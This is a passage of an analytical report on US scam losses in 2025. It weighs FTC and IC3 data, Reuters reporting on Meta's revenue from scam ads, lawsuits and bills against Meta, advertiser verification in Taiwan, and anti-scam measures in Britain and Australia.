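| Phone call | $1.1 billion | 11% | 26.3% | $600 |
| Text message | $639 million | 7% | 14.9% | $700 |
| Email | $569 million | 10% | 24.2% | $82 |

(BBB counts websites only, without apps.)

In the FTC's data, people lost more money to scams that began on social media than to those that began any other way, a total of $2.1 billion, though the typical victim lost little. More than 40% of those who lost money on social media had ordered something they saw in an ad, usually a product that never arrived. Investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion of the $2.1 billion.

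Facebook accounted for $794 million in scam losses, WhatsApp for $425 million and Instagram for $234 million. Together, the three platforms accounted for $1.45 billion, about 70% of the social media total. The FTC says people lost far more on Facebook alone than to text or email scams, which is true of each separately but not of the two combined.

The five channels in the table account for $5.5 billion of the $15.9 billion in fraud losses the FTC counted for 2025, a large gap that gets little attention. Some of the rest began in other ways, such as in person, and many reports probably lack a contact method. Meta's share is about 26% of losses in the five channels but only 9% of all losses reported to the FTC. The true share could be well above 9%, since some of the unassigned losses must also have begun on Meta's services.

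The rise in losses from social media scams is less dramatic than the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) suggests. In the foreword to its July update, CFA quotes the FTC as saying that these scams produced "far more in losses [than the year before]". CFA added the words in brackets, and the FTC's yearly figures show a rise of only about 10%, from $1.9 billion to $2.1 billion. The eightfold increase since 2020 is correct, but most of it happened by 2023.

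Even the 10% increase in losses that people traced to social media needs a correction, because the FTC collected no reports during the 43-day government shutdown in 2025. If nobody filed late, a full year of reports would have put the increase between 20% and 25%. But the same gap affects the FTC's total for all fraud, which rose by about 25% without any correction, so losses traced to social media grew more slowly than fraud losses as a whole.

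A poll gives some independent support for Facebook's prominence. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) surveyed 1,133 adults in February, with a margin of error of four percentage points. About 4 in 10 of those who had received scam attempts had seen at least one on Facebook or Messenger in the past few years, and about 2 in 10 had seen one on WhatsApp, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). These figures cover attempts, most of which presumably failed. They also don't show that an hour on Facebook is riskier than an hour elsewhere, because Facebook has more American users than most of its rivals.

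CFA's press release also cites GASA's finding that 81% of scam attempts occurred on platforms with a direct-message function. This is different from GASA's figure for social media as a contact channel, which CFA's March edition gives as 32%.

### What Meta's documents say

In November 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents that give a much closer view of a platform's role in scams than any survey does. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes reproduce it in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

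Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10.1% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The category includes illegal casinos and banned medical products, so it is wider than scams. A narrower estimate put revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion a year. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of these ads a day. Both dollar figures measure Meta's advertising revenue, not victims' losses.

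Meta's automated systems estimate how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if that likelihood is at least 95%. Suspicious advertisers below that threshold can stay but have to pay more to win an ad auction. Meta calls this a "penalty bid".

A high threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans, but it also lets more scammers keep advertising. Suppose the system accurately rates 1,000 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudulent. Meta would let 900 scammers keep advertising to avoid banning 100 honest businesses. Penalty bids should discourage some of the 900, though Meta also earns more from each ad that the rest still buy.

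According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of the year. That limit included revenue lost by mistakenly blocking legitimate ads, and it equaled about 4% of the $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from the scam ads it considered most legally risky. According to another document, the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

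The documents also contain good evidence that Meta could reduce scam ads when it tried. In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with banned advertising from China, which accounted for 19% of its revenue from the country. The share fell to 9% in the second half of the year. After Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave input, Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to 16%. Other things may have changed too, but the fall and rebound closely followed the changes in enforcement.

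### Meta's reply

Meta says the documents give a selective and distorted picture. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta made the estimate to check its planned spending on fraud prevention, and then went ahead with that spending. He also said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to.

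Stone said penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. He also said the China team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the company objected that the documents covered its attempts to measure the problem but left out much of what it had done about it.

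Meta also said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

Stone declined to give a corrected revenue figure. At a London conference in early 2026, another Meta manager, Rima Amin, called the 10% figure a misinterpretation and said that real scams "might" have made up 3–4% of 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). That would be $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion of Meta's $164.5 billion revenue that year.

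Amin's estimate corrects the $16 billion figure, which CFA still uses in its July press release without mentioning that Meta disputes it. But Amin's estimate is not far below the $7 billion that the leaked documents give for higher-risk scam ads, so the two sides are much closer than the argument over 10% suggests. Meta's executives also took the 10.1% figure seriously enough to base targets on it, aiming for 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

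The other figures are hard to judge. A count of removed ads doesn't show how many Meta missed. User reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because people had stopped bothering to report them. Meta estimated that in 2023 it ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports from users about scammers messaging them.

In May 2025, Meta's safety staff calculated that one in three successful American scams involved Facebook, Instagram or another Meta service. "Involved" is a loose term, since a scam may start by text and move to WhatsApp. But the estimate supports CFA's argument better than the BBB percentages do, because Meta has the best data and good reason not to exaggerate.

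### The lawsuits

CFA's July update includes three cases that seek to hold Meta liable for scam advertising. CFA filed one in Washington, D.C., and Santa Clara County, California, brought another as a civil prosecution. Both accuse Meta of facilitating scam ads and profiting from them. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, citing the Reuters stories and alleging that Meta knowingly exposed users to fraud. Reuters reported that Meta said it strongly disagreed with those allegations.

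The central legal dispute is about Section 230, a 1996 law under which courts generally can't treat a website as the publisher of what other people post. Meta argues that scammers are responsible for the ads they write. Plaintiffs try to avoid this defense by suing over Meta's own actions and promises, such as selling the ads or assuring users that it removes fraud.

In July 2026, CFA argued in court papers that Section 230 doesn't give Meta the "sweeping immunity" it wants, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

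Other plaintiffs have mostly done badly this year:

- In June a federal judge threw out a suit over fraudsters' property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).
- Another federal judge dismissed a proposed class action claiming that Meta's AI tools had enabled investment scams. As Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* explains, the reason was that federal securities law barred the claims under state law.
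- In August Meta invoked Section 230 against a suit over ads that used the faces of real financial advisers (Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, adds that the plaintiffs had conceded a key point). In what appears to be the same case, the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

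None of these decisions binds the courts hearing the three cases that CFA lists, and government plaintiffs can use consumer protection laws that private investors can't.

An appeal by Facebook users who lost money to fake ads may matter more. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states held, in *Calise v. Meta*, that Section 230 doesn't protect the company from claims that it broke its own promises to users. The same court is now considering what Meta promised. The users say Meta can keep scammers off the platform, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta argued in September that its terms of service don't commit it to the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content. Meta also argued that its statement about taking "appropriate action" only warns people that it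 may remove their posts.

If Meta won on that point, users would have little to sue over unless Congress changed the law. The Wisconsin Better Business Bureau's *Illegal scams, legal tools* (2026) proposes that Congress add an exception for fraud to Section 230.

### The bills and the Speechify complaint

CFA backs new legislation as well as lawsuits. Its July press release names three bills:

| Bill | Where | What it would require |
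|---|---|---|
| SCAM Act | Congress, both chambers | Platforms verify advertisers and act against fraudulent content |
| Fraudulent Social Media Advertising Prevention Act | New York | Platforms verify advertisers and screen ads for fraud before publishing them |
| Senior Chatbot Protection Act | Congress | Companies clearly disclose when a customer is dealing with AI |

All three bills were proposals when CFA published its update in July. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 or, for New York legislation, before the state's legislative term ends with 2026.

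New York's bill would go further than the SCAM Act by making platforms check each ad before it runs. That would catch a verified advertiser who submits a fraudulent ad. It would also cost more and delay honest ads, and a filter used before publication can make the same mistakes as one used afterwards.

The chatbot bill would do the least to reduce the losses in CFA's report. It would require businesses such as banks and shops to disclose that their assistants are machines, but a scam compound in Cambodia that already breaks fraud laws would ignore the requirement. Disclosure could help indirectly if people came to expect it, but they might also take a missing notice as proof that they were talking to a person.

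On July 27, 2026, the day before its update, CFA also asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify, which sells text-to-speech software. CFA accuses the company of facilitating impersonation scams through voice cloning. An identifiable supplier is easier to regulate than an anonymous scammer, and people are poor at recognizing cloned voices. But losses from "distress" calls, the scam best suited to voice cloning, were a little over $5 million in the FBI's 2025 figures. Even allowing for many unreported or unrecognized cases, stricter rules for voice cloning would affect a small part of the $20.9 billion.

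### Advertiser verification in practice

The Consumer Federation of America wants platforms to verify advertisers before running their ads by checking their identity, business registration and payment details, much as banks do with new customers. Most people can currently buy an ad on Meta with an account that requires only a name, a birthdate and an email address or phone number, so a scammer who is banned can open another account.

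The best evidence on whether verification works comes from Taiwan, which in 2024 ordered large platforms to verify all advertisers. Reuters obtained Meta's internal analysis of the results. Before the rule, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules against false advertising or banned products. Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there, and the company complied.

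Estimates of how much verification reduces scam ads vary widely. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan's government says investment scam ads fell 96% and impersonation ads 94%. Its figures cover only two kinds of scam and a longer period, during which the government also built an AI system to scan ads, opened a website for public reports and fined Meta about $590,000. Meta's figure is the better estimate of the effect of verification alone, though "up to" means the effect was sometimes smaller. Neither source shows how much money people in Taiwan lost before and after.

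The limited effect of verification makes sense. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, so verified advertisers still produced about a third of it. Scammers can also get around verification by using stolen identity documents, paying someone else to register, or taking over an honest business's account.

Many scams on social media don't involve ads. Meta estimated that users see 22 billion "organic" scam attempts a day, such as fake profiles and marketplace listings, on top of 15 billion scam ads. Reuters gives the example of a Canadian air force recruiter whose hijacked Facebook account promoted a cryptocurrency scheme to friends. One of them, a former colleague, lost C$40,000. The account was still up about a month after the hijacking, and the recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before taking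 it down. Answering those reports would have helped, but verifying advertisers would not have, because the scheme wasn't promoted through ads.

A rough calculation suggests how much verification could do in the United States. Suppose Meta is involved in a third of successful scams, that ads account for 40% of those (15 billion out of 37 billion), and that verification prevents 29% of the ad-based ones:

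1/3 × 0.40 × 0.29 = about 4% of successful scams

Using Taiwan's 96% instead gives about 13%. The calculation assumes that an ad is as likely to lead to a loss as a fake profile, which nobody has shown, and it measures the share of scams prevented rather than the share of money saved. The latter would be lower if ads mostly lead to small purchases, and higher if they bring in a large share of investment victims. Stone's remark that verification is "not a silver bullet" is fair, since in either case it looks worthwhile but unlikely to solve most of the problem.

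The objection that advertiser verification displaces scams is also partly right. When Taiwan blocked unverified advertisers, Meta's system showed their ads to people in other countries, and Meta recovered much of the revenue. An American rule would also push ads to other countries, but Americans would still be better off. For them, the more serious risk is that scammers switch to other channels. Reports of scam texts to BBB rose from 8,000 in 2024 to 21,839 in 2025, and reports of scam calls rose from 19,403 to 38,523. Meta says scam reports on its platforms fell by half over the same period. This pattern is consistent with displacement, although more people may simply have started reporting texts and calls to BBB.

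Cost is a weaker objection for a company of Meta's size. Its staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue because some advertisers would no longer be able to advertise. The lost revenue could reach $7.9 billion a year, but part of it is income from fraud. For a small business, the main burden would be handing over identity documents, which the platform would then have to keep safe. Publicly displaying advertisers' names would also raise a privacy problem for people who sell from home. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, so verification is evidently manageable.

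Meta has meanwhile been expanding advertiser verification on its own initiative. According to PPC Land, verified advertisers brought in 55% of its ad revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and Meta aims for 90% by the end of 2026, with low-risk businesses making up the rest. That remaining 10% could still contain all of the 3–4% that Amin attributed to real scams, so the effect on scams depends largely on how well Meta identifies low-risk businesses.

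CFA also wants platforms to publish quarterly figures on scam reports, removals and response times, which could settle some of these questions at little expense. In the AP-NORC poll, 45% of people who had been scammed told the platform, compared with 28% who told local or state authorities and 15% who told federal law enforcement. Platforms therefore hold more victim reports than the police do. But the published figures would need outside checks. When Japanese regulators began searching Meta's public ad library for scams, Meta's staff ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found, which Reuters says made the results look cleaner than the platform was. Stone replied that removing scam ads from the library also removes them from Meta's services.

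### Britain's refunds and Australia's programme

Since October 7, 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment companies to refund most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop scams.

Australia chose a coordinated approach and in July 2023 opened the National Anti-Scam Centre, where government agencies, banks, phone companies and platforms share information and take down scam websites. The centre's loss figures combine several sources, including reports from banks, so they depend less on victims contacting the government than IC3's figures do. The British figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, and show losses before refunds.

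| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, transfers victims were tricked into making | £485 million | £460 million | £451 million |
| Australia, all scams | A$3.1 billion | A$2.7 billion | A$2.0 billion |
| United States, all losses reported to IC3 | $10.3 billion | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion |

The British rule applied for less than three months of 2024, so it can't explain much of that year's small fall in losses. UK Finance reported that cases fell by about 20% in 2024 while losses fell only 2%. In the first half of 2025, the first full six months under the rule, cases fell again but losses rose 12%, mainly because of investment scams. These figures show no sign that refunds reduced the amount stolen. Refunds clearly helped victims, who got most of their money back, but the banks bear the loss and the scammer keeps the money. Critics also worried that guaranteed refunds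 would make customers careless. The fall in cases doesn't support that, though it doesn't rule it out.

The rule would be hard to copy in the United States because in most American investment scams, the money leaves the country through the victim's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange. A British bank doesn't have to refund a transfer to such an account, even if the victim then sends the money on to a scammer.

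In Australia, losses fell by about a third in two years, while reported losses in the United States rose by 60%. The centre can't account for the whole fall, since losses were already falling in the year it opened and Australian banks introduced their own limits on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges in the same period. Some scammers may also have moved on to richer or less protected countries. The threat of large fines under a new law can't explain the fall, because parliament passed that law only in February 2025. Still, the combined effect of measures on phone calls, websites and payments explains the evidence better than any single measure does, and it is consistent with the timing.

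Australia's experience shows that American losses do not have to keep rising just because scammers have AI, since AI is available in Australia too. It does not prove that American losses would fall by a third.

### Did weak regulation and agency cuts raise losses?

Winters sees weak AI regulation and cuts at consumer protection agencies as part of the problem.

A lack of regulation can't by itself explain a change between 2024 and 2025, because the United States had no general federal law on AI in either year. Winters's argument holds only if scammers used AI more in 2025, and in ways that a law would have stopped. They probably did use it more, but it is doubtful that a law would have stopped scammers abroad, who can run freely available models that no American company controls. Rules could have more effect on suppliers such as voice-cloning companies.

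In February 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises banks and payment companies, told its staff to stop most work. In April it tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, but courts blocked the dismissals. In July Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half. The FTC planned a smaller reduction, from about 1,300 staff to about 1,100.

The timing fits poorly with the claim that these cuts caused much of the rise. Losses reported to IC3 grew 33% in 2024, before the cuts, and 26% in 2025. Growth might have slowed further without the cuts, but the yearly totals show no break in the trend. Neither agency did much to stop overseas investment scams, which account for the largest losses. Investigations also take years, so a drop in their number in the spring would have had little effect on scams by December.

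The clearest link between weaker enforcement and scam losses is through refunds. In December 2024 the CFPB sued the operator of the payment service Zelle and three large banks for failing to protect customers from fraud, but it dropped the case in March 2025. A win might have pushed banks to block more payments or repay more victims, but not in time to change the 2025 figures. The cuts to enforcement may do more harm in later years, once scammers and banks have had time to notice them.

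The government shutdown may also have affected the 2025 figures. While the FTC wasn't collecting reports, some victims may have gone to IC3 instead. That would have raised IC3's total, and with it CFA's estimate, without any increase in actual losses. No published figure shows how many people did so.
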